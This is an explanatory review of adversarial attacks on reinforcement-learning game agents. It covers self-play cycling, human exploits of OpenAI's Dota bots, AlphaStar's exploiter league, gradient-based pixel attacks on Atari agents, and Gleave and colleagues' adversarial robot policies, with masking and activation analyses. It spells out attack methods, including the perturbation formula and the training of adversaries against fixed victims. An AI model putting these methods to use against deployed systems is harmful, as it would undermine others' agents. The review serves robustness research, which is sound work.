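"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" (2017) mainly tested agents on laser tag, played on a grid where each agent sees only the area around it, mostly in front. An agent hit twice by the other's beam returns to a starting position, and the shooter gets a point. In two other games, agents collected apples in one and walked to a destination in the other.

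| Game and map | Trained together | Trained apart | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Collecting apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Walking to a destination | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The published averages for small3 actually give 60.7%, so one of the three figures in that row must be slightly off.)

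The losses were large only where the agents had to react to each other, and they grew as the maps got bigger and the other player was more often out of view. The new partner had gone through identical training and differed only by chance, and nobody had tried to make it difficult to play with.

These figures add up both players' rewards, so they show that the pair scored fewer points but not which player did worse. They therefore do not measure exploitability. Laser tag is also not zero-sum under Lanctot and colleagues' scoring, since a player loses no points when hit. The experiment does show that an agent can look competent with its training partner and behave quite differently with an unfamiliar one. When Lanctot and colleagues trained agents against mixtures of earlier policies instead, the losses on the three laser-tag maps fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%.

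### Going in circles

Self-play can also cycle, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues devised a second example in which agents can change by small steps, as neural networks do. In their *disc game* an agent is a point in a disc, and agent $v$ scores

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

against agent $w$. For two agents at the same distance $r$ from the centre, this equals $r^2 \sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the anticlockwise angle from $v$ to $w$. An agent therefore beats everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone less than half a turn clockwise.

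Suppose each round of self-play moves the agent 30 degrees clockwise around the disc, which is enough to beat the previous version. After six rounds the agent only draws with its original version, and after seven it loses to it. After twelve it is back where it started, even though each version beat the one before. Self-play has brought it no closer to the equilibrium, which is the centre of the disc, where an agent draws with every opponent.

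*Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (Zhong, Zhou and Peng, 2020) found that self-play against the latest opponent oscillates even in Matching Pennies, a game where two players each show a side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ.

Balduzzi and colleagues also ran self-play on Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. Self-play's final agent did worse than the populations of agents that three other methods produced by training against mixtures of earlier agents. But the full collection of agents that self-play had generated slightly outperformed two of those three populations, so much of self-play's weakness in Blotto came from discarding earlier agents. In a second game, self-play remained the worst method even with all its agents kept.

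Both games are extreme cases, chosen because they contain many cycles. They don't show how much cycling matters in games like Go or Dota 2, where one player can simply be much better than another.

### What human players found in Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI started with a bot for the one-on-one version. The company's announcement, *Dota 2* (11 August 2017), reported that the bot had learned from scratch by self-play and had gone undefeated against many top professionals.

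The bot was undefeated in matches, but not in every game. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days later, records that the professional player Pajkatt lost to the bot 2–1, winning his game with an unusual purchase. He bought a magic wand early, lured the bot into a fight and used the wand to heal. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced anyone who had a wand so early. OpenAI added the purchase to the list of options used in training.

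OpenAI then set up the bot at a tournament and invited players to beat it by any means they could. They played over 1,000 games, and the methods that worked fell into three types:

- Players lured the computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them as soon as the soldiers appeared. Eventually dozens were following the player around the map, and the bot lost its tower by attrition.
- Players bought two items that made them much faster than the bot at the start, used the speed to get a quick first kill, and then needed only one more.
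- Very skilled players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five of their hero's ranged attacks in quick succession.

The last of these is just good play, but leading a crowd of soldiers around the map is much closer to an adversarial policy, since it wins without outfighting the bot. OpenAI concluded that the bot "can still be confused in situations very different from what it's seen". OpenAI expected that more training could fix each exploit, as it had with the magic wand, but thought the five-a-side game would need a system that could handle strange situations in general.

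OpenAI Five trained for ten months, playing against its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20% (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). According to the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), the older opponents were used to avoid "strategy collapse" and make the agent robust to a wide range of play. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0.

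A few days later, OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days, partly to find out whether players could consistently exploit it with creative or unusual play. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 (99.4%). Twenty-nine teams accounted for its 42 losses, some beating it more than once. In 3,140 of its wins, the human players had abandoned the game, sometimes before it properly began. Excluding those games, it won 4,075 and lost 42, a 99.0% win rate.

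OpenAI Five lost less than 1% of its games against the public. This is much stronger evidence of robustness than two games against champions, but it depends on who was playing. Berner and colleagues also trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in two months, and it eventually beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. Rerun was simply a stronger player and was not trained to exploit OpenAI Five. Its wins still show that a near-perfect record against the public does not rule out losing almost every game to another opponent.

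### AlphaStar's exploiters

DeepMind went further by building the search for weaknesses into the training of AlphaStar, its program for playing StarCraft II. Players in this game choose one of three races with different units, then gather resources, build armies and fight. DeepMind had found that even training against all past versions of an agent was not enough to produce strong agents. It compared its solution to human players practising with friends, who help by exposing a player's flaws and need not be able to beat everyone else.

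*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a *league* of agents. Three main agents, one per race, had to learn to beat every player in the league. Three *main exploiters* trained against the main agents, and six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that would beat the whole league. The league regularly added frozen copies of all these agents and grew to almost 900 players in 44 days.

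Vinyals and colleagues gave the agents +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no extra reward to exploiters for finding a flaw. Exploiters differed from the other agents mainly in whom they played. A main exploiter faced the current main agents, with some practice against their earlier versions when it was winning less than 20% of its games. Once it beat all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or ran out of time, it left a frozen copy in the league and returned to its starting point to look for another flaw. This is very close to training an adversary, except that the victim keeps learning.

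For this to help, the main agents had to meet the exploiters often enough to learn from them. Half of a main agent's games were against past members of the league, with the probability of choosing opponent $B$ proportional to

$$(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B])^p.$$

With $p = 2$, an agent that beats three opponents 95%, 80% and 40% of the time will play them in about 1%, 10% and 89% of these games. Uniform sampling would give each opponent a third, and a rare but effective exploit could go almost unnoticed among hundreds of easy opponents.

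Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in shorter runs on one map, with both sides playing the same race. They measured each agent's Elo rating against a set of test opponents, and its win rate against the past version of itself that it beat least often.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Win rate against hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version (plain self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
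| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1273 | 70% |
| Half plain self-play, half hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play came within 21 points of the best rating, but the ratings did not show that its win rate against whichever earlier version of the agent it found hardest to beat averaged below 50%.

Adding main exploiters to the mixed method in the last row raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. A second measure, which compares whole populations with each using its best mix of agents, rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. The ratings may slightly overstate the full league's strength because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the main training run, the kind of opponent that training against league exploiters prepares an agent for.

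The exploiters were specialists. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each agent beat the next at least 70% of the time, and found about 3 million involving at least one exploiter but only around 200 among main agents alone. Main exploiters also became less successful as training went on, which the researchers took as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust.

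That reading is reasonable, but the search was limited because every agent, including the exploiters, began by imitating human players and was penalized for straying from human-like play. This made exploration possible in a game with around 10<sup>26</sup> choices at each step, but it also made exploiters less likely to discover strategies no human would try.

AlphaStar's final version rated above 99.8% of ranked human players on the game's official server. It played anonymously, so opponents could not study it and return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues state that the test did not directly measure exploitation under repeated play. In DeepMind's blog post, the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

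### Changing what an agent sees

Security researchers had meanwhile been attacking single agents. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents trained on four Atari games, using a method from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it. The agents' input was the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1.

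Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be a cost that rises as the network with parameters $\theta$, given image $x$, moves away from its preferred action $y$. The attack adds

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss, and the attack shifts the pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. Each shift has little effect alone, but the effects of all 28,224 add up because each is chosen to raise the loss. In many cases a shift of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. Another version of the attack changed a few pixels a lot, for example by drawing a fake ball in Pong below the real one.

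An attacker without access to the victim's network could train a separate agent on the same game, then use the input changes that fooled it against the victim. These changes worked less well than those made with access, but still did serious damage in most of the games. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reports that such changes were far more effective than random noise, and that an attacker could save effort by changing only the frames where the agent's estimate of future reward was high. In late 2019, *Minimalistic Attacks* studied attacks that altered only a fraction of the input at selected moments, without access to the network's weights.

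All of these attacks assume that someone can edit the input after the game produces it and before the agent reads it. The game itself is unaffected, but the agent acts on false information about it. A shift of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so saving the screen as an ordinary image file would erase it. The attacker therefore has to change the numbers inside the victim's software.

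An opponent in a game usually cannot alter the victim's observations directly. It chooses its own actions, and the rules or the physics then determine what the victim observes. A Go player can only place one stone on a legal point each turn. A sumo humanoid observes its opponent's position and joint angles, which the opponent can change only by moving. The limits are looser outside games. For example, Huang and colleagues suggested that someone might paint marks on a road to confuse a self-driving car. The closest a simulated wrestler can come to this is to put its own body into a position that the victim has rarely seen.

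## The 2019 attack on simulated robots

In May 2019 Gleave and colleagues tested whether a robot could beat a well-trained opponent by how it positioned and moved its body. They trained a new opponent against each of the runners, kickers and wrestlers that Bansal and colleagues had released, without changing them. In two of the games the new opponents never stood up, yet they beat most of the released robots more often than ordinary opponents did.

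### What the attacker can do

In security research, a *threat model* describes what an attacker knows and can do. In the 2019 attack, the attacker controls one of the two robots. It can play against the victim as often as it likes and see how the victim acts, but it cannot read the victim's weights or the activity inside its network. The victim's policy is fixed but includes some randomness, so the same situation can produce slightly different movements.

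At each step the victim observes the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on its body, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The adversary changes those opponent joint positions whenever it moves, and it may also push or trip the victim, since these are contact games. The pixel attacks of 2017 could make almost any small change to the victim's input, whereas here the physics simulator limits what the adversary can do. Adam Gleave explained in a December 2020 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP that two limbs cannot occupy the same space, each joint has a limited range, and the adversary still has to obey the rules of the game it is trying to win.

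Gleave and colleagues compare this to driving and trading. A driver can affect what another car's camera records by steering, but cannot make a building disappear from the image. A trader's orders show up in everyone's market data, but the trader cannot rewrite anyone else's orders.

The attack assumes unlimited practice against the victim, which is hard to get outside a simulator. Nobody could play millions of steps against a stranger's car, for example, so a real attacker would need a copy of the victim. Gleave and colleagues suggest buying the product and resetting it to factory settings whenever it adapts, or training a network to imitate the victim and practising against that. The trained adversary might then beat the real system until that system adapted. Their experiments did not test these methods and attacked the released policies directly.

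### Games and win conditions

Gleave and colleagues used three of the four games that Bansal and colleagues had designed, and ran one of them with two kinds of body. They left out the fourth, Run to Goal, because it differs from You Shall Not Pass only in how a player wins.

| Game | Victim | Adversary | How the adversary wins | Number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner | Blocker | The runner does not reach the finish line | 1 |
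| Kick and Defend | Kicker | Goalkeeper | The kicker does not score, and the goalkeeper stays within 3 units of the goal | 3 |
| Sumo Humans | Humanoid wrestler | Humanoid wrestler | The victim falls and the adversary is still standing | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | Four-legged wrestler | Four-legged wrestler | Same as Sumo Humans | 4 |

The runner responds only to its current observation. The other ten victims use LSTMs, a type of network that carries information forward from earlier steps.

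In the first two games the adversary wins by default if the victim does nothing useful, which makes the attack much easier. Gleave told Filan that the team had tried both roles in early experiments and concentrated on the goalkeeper because that role seemed to work slightly better. An adversarial kicker would have to make the goalkeeper fail and then get the ball into the net. He suspected that such a policy exists but would be hard to find with reinforcement learning, because it requires two different behaviours in the right order.

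In the wrestling games, Bansal and colleagues had counted a game as a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues changed this to a loss for the wrestler that fell, so that an adversary could win without making contact.

The new rule was fair to the victims, even though they had trained under the old one. Bansal and colleagues had penalised both wrestlers 1000 points for a draw, the same penalty as for a loss. A victim that fell over untouched had therefore always received the same penalty as a loser, and the new rule gave it no extra reason to stay upright.

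### Training the adversary

The attack used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the same reinforcement learning algorithm that had trained the victims. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and limits how far the policy can shift in one update. In symbols, it maximises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big],$$

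where $A$ measures how much better than expected the action turned out, and $\rho$ is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Gleave and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. Once a good action is 1.2 times as likely as before, making it likelier still brings no further gain in that update.

The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Early in their training, the victims had earned rewards for standing and walking. Each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 1%, so a win 100 steps away was worth 37% of an immediate one, and a win 300 steps away was worth 5%.

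The adversary's network started with random weights, so in its first games it moved aimlessly against an opponent that had trained for hundreds of millions of steps. Gleave recalled thinking "There's no way this is going to work", and credited his co-author Michael Dennis with being stubborn enough to keep trying.

The adversary had more early wins to learn from in some games than in others. A randomly moving goalkeeper won between about a third and a half of its games, while a randomly moving blocker won fewer than one in a hundred. Across thousands of games, even the blocker's rate yields occasional wins that PPO can build on.

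Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, between 1.5% and 2.9% of the 680 million to 1,360 million steps used to train the victims. The algorithm collected 16,384 steps before each round of updates, so a run had about 1,220 rounds. One run took around eight hours on four processor cores, but the whole project needed more computation because Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries per victim from different random seeds and reported the best. They had also tried 100 random combinations of training settings on Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans. Keeping the best of five is reasonable for an attack, since a real attacker could do the same.

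### Win rates

Each figure for an adversary comes from 1000 games, so chance could shift it by at most about three percentage points. The table combines results from the paper with those on the slides of a talk by Gleave and colleagues. Where a game has three victims, the table shows the median one, ranked by how far the adversary's win rate exceeded that of the best normal opponent, except in the last column, which covers all the victims.

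| Game | Best normal opponent | Adversary | Random or motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | Under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | 30% to 50% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | Under 1% |

The adversary's advantage is largest in You Shall Not Pass. A normal blocker follows the runner and tries to get in its way. In Weights & Biases' re-run of the original code, *Adversarial Policies in Multi-Agent Settings*, the adversarial blocker instead curls up into a ball on the ground, and the runner often stumbles and falls on its way past. Gleave (2020) states in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that the adversary never touches the victim in this game or in Kick and Defend.

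Comparing the adversary with the normal blocker is complicated because the two trained for different rewards. Bansal and colleagues' blocker earned 1000 points for a win if it was still standing, but nothing if it had fallen. Under that scheme the adversary would have averaged −140 points per game, because it would have earned nothing for its wins and lost 1000 points in each of the 14% of games it lost. The normal blocker, which won 47% of its games, would have averaged −60 if it was standing after every win. It would have scored worse than the adversary only if it had fallen in more than about a sixth of its wins.

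The runner's training partner therefore had little incentive to learn that lying down works. The standing bonus similarly encouraged goalkeepers to stay upright. This makes the result weaker evidence against self-play in general, since self-play can only be expected to find tactics that its rewards favour.

But rewards are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gleave told Filan that the team had also tried starting the attack from normal opponents instead of random weights, training them further against the fixed victim. Although these opponents already won many of their games, the extra training did not improve them. Gleave took this as a sign that self-play had reached a local equilibrium.

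### Goalkeepers on the ground

In Kick and Defend, a normal goalkeeper moves from side to side to match the kicker, while the adversarial goalkeeper falls over and flails its limbs. In the videos from Weights & Biases, the kicker hesitates, runs out of time, falls on the way to the ball or misses it. In February 2020, MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* opened with one such scene, in which the kicker does a sideways dance and collapses. The article wrongly said that Gleave's team had also trained the victims.

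Against the median kicker, the adversary raised the goalkeeper's win rate from 80% to 93%. This 13-point gain is much smaller than the 39-point gain in You Shall Not Pass. The kicker was evidently not very reliable even without the adversary.

### Wrestlers that kneel

A humanoid that drops to the ground in Sumo loses immediately, so the adversary could not use that tactic as it had in the other games. Instead, it learned to kneel in a stable position near the centre of the ring. Videos from Weights & Biases show it leaning back with its arms flailing or stretched out behind it. Normal wrestlers set their legs wide and approach slowly with their arms in front. The victims often had trouble getting close to the adversary, and sometimes lost their balance and toppled backwards or out of the ring.

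The first victim fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle the adversary. Gleave told Filan that the victims' developers had pushed one of their agents with random forces and that it had coped well. Against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of its games, less than the best normal opponents did. (Gleave and colleagues give these figures as 63% and 44% elsewhere in the paper, which is why the table has 63%.)

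Gleave still found the result surprising, because the adversary did nearly as well as a normal wrestler without trying to knock anyone over. The behaviour is odd, but the result is less convincing as evidence of a hidden weakness, because an ordinary wrestler would have done better against either of those two victims.

The attack worked badly in Sumo Ants, where the adversary never won more than 12% of its games against any of the four victims. Gleave and colleagues attribute this mainly to the ant's simpler body, which gives the adversary fewer joint positions to vary. Gleave also acknowledged to Filan that ants are harder to topple because they have four legs and a low centre of mass. An ant that applies constant force to its joints stays up, while a humanoid has to balance all the time. He agreed that pitting an ant adversary against a humanoid victim would help separate the two explanations,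 but Bansal and colleagues had not trained agents for that match.

### Random and motionless opponents

None of these victims had trained against a robot lying on the ground, so any such robot might have confused them. Gleave and colleagues tested this with two simple opponents, one that moved its joints at random and one that applied no force to them. Both kinds of humanoid soon collapse. Gleave told Filan that the random one looks much like the adversary to a human viewer.

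In You Shall Not Pass, neither the opponent that twitched on the ground nor the one that lay still won even 1% of its games, but the runner lost 86% of the time to an opponent trained against it. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the adversary had found a weakness specific to the victim, though it comes from a single victim because Bansal and colleagues had released only one runner.

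The control is much less reassuring in Kick and Defend, where the random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of their games because the kickers often failed to score even when nobody was defending. Between about a third and a half of the adversary's wins could therefore be games that any collapsed goalkeeper would have won. The adversary still won far more often than these goalkeepers, so it must have made the kickers worse, but its 93% win rate overstates its effect.

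In Sumo Humans, the random and motionless opponents also won less than 1% of their games, but this is weak evidence. They collapse, and a wrestler loses as soon as it falls, however confused the victim is. A fairer control would have been a wrestler that knelt in a stable but arbitrary position. If the first victim had toppled in front of that too, almost any kneeling opponent would have been enough to beat it.

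Gleave and colleagues conclude that most of the victims are robust to typical unfamiliar behaviour, and that unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the adversaries' success. This is convincing for the runner, but even there, two crude opponents cover only a small part of what a body on the ground can do, and the control cannot show how rare the harmful postures are. They might be a few exact positions or a fairly broad family that random twitching misses.

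Ordinary testing would probably not have exposed the runner's weakness. Gleave points out that the adversaries do not look challenging to a human, so a tester designing difficult cases by hand would have had no reason to include them. He also told Filan that the victims' developers had evaluated them well by the field's standards.

### A second implementation

Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes an independent version of the attack on the same victims. The new blocker won 71% of its games, compared with about half for the normal blocker, and again won by falling down and moving with no apparent purpose. The runner beat random and motionless blockers more than 98% of the time. The main result therefore does not depend on one team's code or one lucky training run.

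The results for Kick and Defend were more mixed. The adversary won 81% of its games against the most vulnerable kicker, which ran out of time, apparently without kicking the ball. The table below gives the share of games each kicker won.

| Kicker | Against its normal goalkeeper | Against its adversary | Against a random goalkeeper | Against a motionless goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 38% | 62% | 60% |
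| Second | 33% | 33% | 45% | 41% |
| Third | 39% | 18% | 68% | 61% |

The first and third kickers did much worse against their adversaries, but the second kicker lost no more often to its adversary than to its normal goalkeeper. All three failed in at least 30% of their games against goalkeepers that did not try to defend, much as in the original experiment.

In Sumo Humans the new adversaries won 70%, 12% and 36% of their games against the three victims, compared with roughly 88%, 62% and 45% in the original. Anyone who had run only the new attack would have thought the second victim almost safe, although it lost most of its games to the original adversary. The attack failed again in Sumo Ants, where the adversary barely moved and seemed to stall its opponent, but the victims won most of the games.

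Repeating the attack on the same released agents could not show whether other agents share their weaknesses. In their talk, Gleave and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that they had tested only one set of games, with victims that had all trained by self-play. They added that an adversary's actions in these games affect what the victim observes in a quite simple way, because moving a joint directly changes one of the positions in the victim's input.

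## Why the robot victims failed

The win rates do not show how the adversaries won. A blocker curled up on the ground might physically obstruct the runner, or observing the blocker might make the runner fail.

### Hiding the opponent from the victim

To find out why the victims failed, Gleave and colleagues blindfolded them by replacing the part of their input that reports the opponent's joint positions with a constant, typical of an opponent at the start of a game. They did not change the victims' weights or retrain the adversary. The table shows how often each blocker won in You Shall Not Pass.

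| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Masking made the runner much worse against the normal blocker, as expected, because it could no longer see its opponent. Against the adversary, the normal runner usually lost, but the masked runner won 99% of the time. The masked runner had the same body and network and faced the same opponent on the ground. It lacked only information about that opponent's position, so this information must have made the normal runner fail.

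This check is useful because an adversary can also win by exploiting the rules. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a later attack that can exploit a game's unfairness even when the adversary has little influence on the victim's decisions. You Shall Not Pass favours the blocker, which wins by default. But if that advantage were enough for a blocker on the ground to win, the masked runner would have lost often too.

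Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in the other games. In an independent replication, Safe RL Team reproduced the effect in You Shall Not Pass, where the masked runner again won 99% of its games against the adversary, but not in the other games. The team attributes the difference to how the mask handled the opponent's position, which the victim in those games observes relative to its own. According to Safe RL Team, the original mask updated this relative position as the victim moved, as if an imaginary opponent were standing still. The team's own mask kept the relative position constant, so the imaginary opponent moved with the victim.

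With the constant mask, the kickers won at most 1% of their games against a goalkeeper that applied no force to its joints, compared with 41% to 61% without the mask. Kickers that can't score against this goalkeeper can't be used to test whether seeing the adversary caused the original losses. The masking result is therefore convincing for the one released runner but much less certain for the other victims.

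Gleave and colleagues also note that an ideal Bayesian agent, which updates its beliefs correctly and acts on them, never expects to lose by receiving free information, because it can always ignore what it learns. The runner did far worse against the adversarial blocker when it could see its opponent, but the theorem is about what an agent should expect given its own beliefs, and seeing did help against the kind of blocker the runner had trained with. An agent can still be misled by watching a kind of opponent that its beliefs leave out.

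### Rankings that depend on the opponent

In his 2020 article, Gleave compares these results to rock-paper-scissors because no policy is best against every opponent. A diagram in the slides by Gleave and colleagues shows the four agents in a loop: the adversary beats the normal runner, which beats the normal blocker, which beats the masked runner, which beats the adversary.

The two runners never play each other, and neither do the two blockers, so this is not a literal three-way cycle. One part of the loop is also weak, since the normal runner beats the normal blocker in only 52% or 53% of games.

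The table does show that the two runners' ranking reverses when the blocker changes. Against the normal blocker, the normal runner wins 53% of games and the masked runner wins 22%. Against the adversary, the normal runner wins 14% and the masked runner wins 99%. With 1000 games per pairing, these gaps are much too large to be luck. No set of ratings can produce this pattern if each runner has a rating $r$, each blocker has a rating $b$, and the runner's chance of winning rises with $r - b$, because the higher-rated runner would then do better against both blockers.

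A true three-way cycle appears if each player has to supply a runner and a blocker and plays one game in each role. With these win rates, the average results would be:

| Winning team | Losing team | Average wins in two games |
|---|---|---|
| Normal runner, adversarial blocker | Normal runner, normal blocker | 1.39 to 0.61 |
| Normal runner, normal blocker | Masked runner, normal blocker | 1.31 to 0.69 |
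| Masked runner, normal blocker | Normal runner, adversarial blocker | 1.46 to 0.54 |

So the game is non-transitive, but researchers handicapped one of the runner policies by hand, so this cycle is little evidence of how often cycles occur among agents that anyone would train. Gleave gave Filan an even more artificial example, in which an optimal player is given a detector that makes it resign whenever it recognises one particular weak opponent. That opponent now beats a nearly optimal player, which creates a new cycle in the game.

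Gleave suggests that self-play may be vulnerable because it assumes transitivity. The masking experiment is compatible with this but does not test it. Four finished agents cannot show whether the victims cycled through strategies during training or never met an opponent like the adversary.

### How much of the view the adversary controls

Image classifiers tend to be easier to fool when the attacker can change more inputs. Gleave and colleagues expected victims to be easier to fool, too, when their input includes more information about the opponent's body. They tested this in Sumo, where humanoid and ant robots have the same task. A humanoid's position takes up 24 numbers in its opponent's input, and an ant's takes up 15. As predicted, the adversaries did much better against humanoids than against ants.

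The replication suggests that the attack on ants barely worked. In Safe RL Team's results, the four ant victims won 60% to 69% of their games against the adversaries trained against them, about as many as the 60% to 71% they won against an ant that applied no force.

Ants are also harder to topple than humanoids, so an ant could make the same mistake without falling. Gleave told Filan that robots with more joints are generally harder to control, which makes the two explanations difficult to separate.

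Filan's proposed match between an ant adversary and a humanoid victim could help show whether ants resist attack because they are stable or because the adversary controls fewer of their inputs. The humanoid would be as easy to topple as before, but the adversary would control only 15 of its inputs. Stability would be the better explanation if the humanoid still fell over, while the number of inputs would look more important if it stayed upright. The reverse match would also help, because a humanoid adversary would control 24 inputs of a victim that is hard to knock down. Someone would have to train new victims for both matches and check that the ant was not just tripping the humanoid.

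Even then, the experiment would compare only two body types, and the number of inputs at a single moment may be the wrong measure. Filan pointed out that a victim with memory responds to a sequence of movements, so the adversary can influence many more numbers over a game. Gleave replied that his team's early work on rock-paper-scissors seemed to show that some players with memory could be exploited, even though an opponent has only three moves each round. Memory does not explain the robot results, though, because the ants had it and mostly resisted the attack, while the runner had none and lost badly.

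### Inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues did two further analyses of the victim network's *activations*, the numbers its internal units produce as it turns an observation into an action. They recorded 128 activations at each time step, 64 from each of two layers, to find out whether the adversary put the network into states it rarely entered against normal opponents.

They first fitted a *Gaussian mixture model* to the activations recorded against one normal opponent. This model describes a cloud of data points as a sum of simpler, bell-shaped clouds. The probability density it gives to a set of activations $x$ is

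$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where cloud $k$ has centre $\mu_k$, a shape and spread given by $\Sigma_k$, and a share $w_k$ of the data. A low value of $\log p(x)$ means that the network was seldom in a state like $x$ against the normal opponent. Gleave and colleagues chose 20 clouds after trying between 5 and 80, and kept some of the normal games aside to check the model on data it had not been fitted to. They used 20,000 time steps against each opponent.

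The adversary produced the least probable activations in the victim, followed closely by the randomly moving opponent. Activations against other normal opponents were almost as probable as those from the held-out games, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as improbable as those against the random opponent. Gleave suggested to Filan that the wrestlers might differ more in style, since their win rates against each other varied a lot.

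The second analysis used *t-SNE*, a method that plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions, keeping neighbouring points together where possible. One kicker's activations fell into clearly separate regions depending on whether it faced the adversary, the random goalkeeper or a normal goalkeeper, and they were most spread out against the adversary.

The spread is weak evidence because t-SNE stretches some regions and squeezes others, so a wide patch on the map may not be wide in the original data. Gleave and colleagues also chose the map's main setting from eight candidates because it gave the clearest picture. The separation is more believable because the mixture model found it without using the map. Safe RL Team repeated both analyses and also found that the adversary's activations were very improbable in most cases.

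Still, unusual activations cannot be the whole explanation. The random blocker produced them too, and the runner beat it more than 99% of the time. In Sumo Humans, even ordinary wrestlers produced them.

Some of the strange activations may also be a result of the fall rather than its cause, because the victim observes its own body, and a falling runner gets observations that it rarely gets when running. It would help to look only at the moments before the runner lost its balance. A better test would be to feed the adversary's recorded joint positions to a runner with no opponent in front of it and see whether it falls.

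### Features that work until someone exaggerates them

Gleave suggested to Filan that the victim may fail in those moments because self-play rewards it for using any feature of its opponent that helps it win, even an unreliable one. For example, the direction a goalkeeper faces might predict which way it will dive, so the kicker learns to step the other way. An adversarial goalkeeper could then twist its limbs until this feature is far outside its normal range. The kicker would make its learned adjustment too strongly and lose its balance.

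As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the kicker steps sideways 1 cm for every 3 degrees the goalkeeper turns, and goalkeepers in training never turn more than 30 degrees. The kicker then never steps more than 10 cm in training. If a goalkeeper twists by 150 degrees, the kicker would step 50 cm, and nothing in training gave it a reason to learn that this is too far.

This account fits most of the evidence. Masking removes the exaggerated feature, which prevents the excessive reaction. Random twitching will rarely push the right feature far enough for long enough to have much effect. The account also explains how something the victim learned because it helped against normal opponents could become a weakness.

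But nobody has identified such a feature in any of the victims, and Gleave said he did not think anyone had a great understanding of what was going on. The mixture model measures only how rare a set of activations is, and cannot show whether they are rare because one feature is extreme or because many ordinary ones occur in an unfamiliar combination. A more direct test would vary the opponent's joint positions one at a time in the runner's input and measure how the runner's movements change. If Gleave is right, changing a few of these positions should produce reactions that keep growing well past the point where they are useful.

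### Why self-play left the weakness in place

The fragile-feature account does not explain why the victim's training partner, which trained for far longer than the adversary, did not find the weakness first.

The likeliest answer is that self-play had settled in a local equilibrium. Write $W(b, r)$ for the share of games that blocker $b$ wins against runner $r$. Training has nowhere obvious to go once

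$$W(b', r) \le W(b, r) \quad \text{for every } b' \text{ close to } b,$$

and the same holds for small changes to the runner. A blocker that is good at standing in the way will probably do worse if it leans over a little, and worse again if it falls down without knowing how to lie. The adversary's 86% is on the far side of that dip. It started from random weights and had no upright technique to lose.

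The evidence for this is Gleave's failed attempt to improve normal opponents by training them further against the fixed victim. He also told Filan that an adversary trains for up to 20 million steps against a fixed victim, which brings it reasonably close to a best response. In self-play, an agent might get something like 100,000 steps before its opponent changes, so it only moves a little way towards one.

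Filan suggested that a copy of an agent has the same blind spots. Agents don't play copies of themselves in the games with two different roles, but Gleave thought that a runner and blocker that train only with each other could develop a shared blind spot. If the blocker never exploits a weakness, the runner gains no reward by fixing it. Self-play probably does fix other weaknesses during training. Gleave expected that many of its updates just exploit some silly bug in the current opponent, though he said his results could not confirm this.

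The failed retraining is suggestive, but Gleave gave no figures for it in the interview, and it has a more mundane possible explanation. A trained policy usually acts less randomly than a new one, so it tries fewer new things. The settings that Gleave and colleagues list for their attack include no bonus for random behaviour. The normal opponents may have failed to improve because they hardly explored, even if small changes would have made them play better. Repeating the experiment with more randomness would show which explanation is right.

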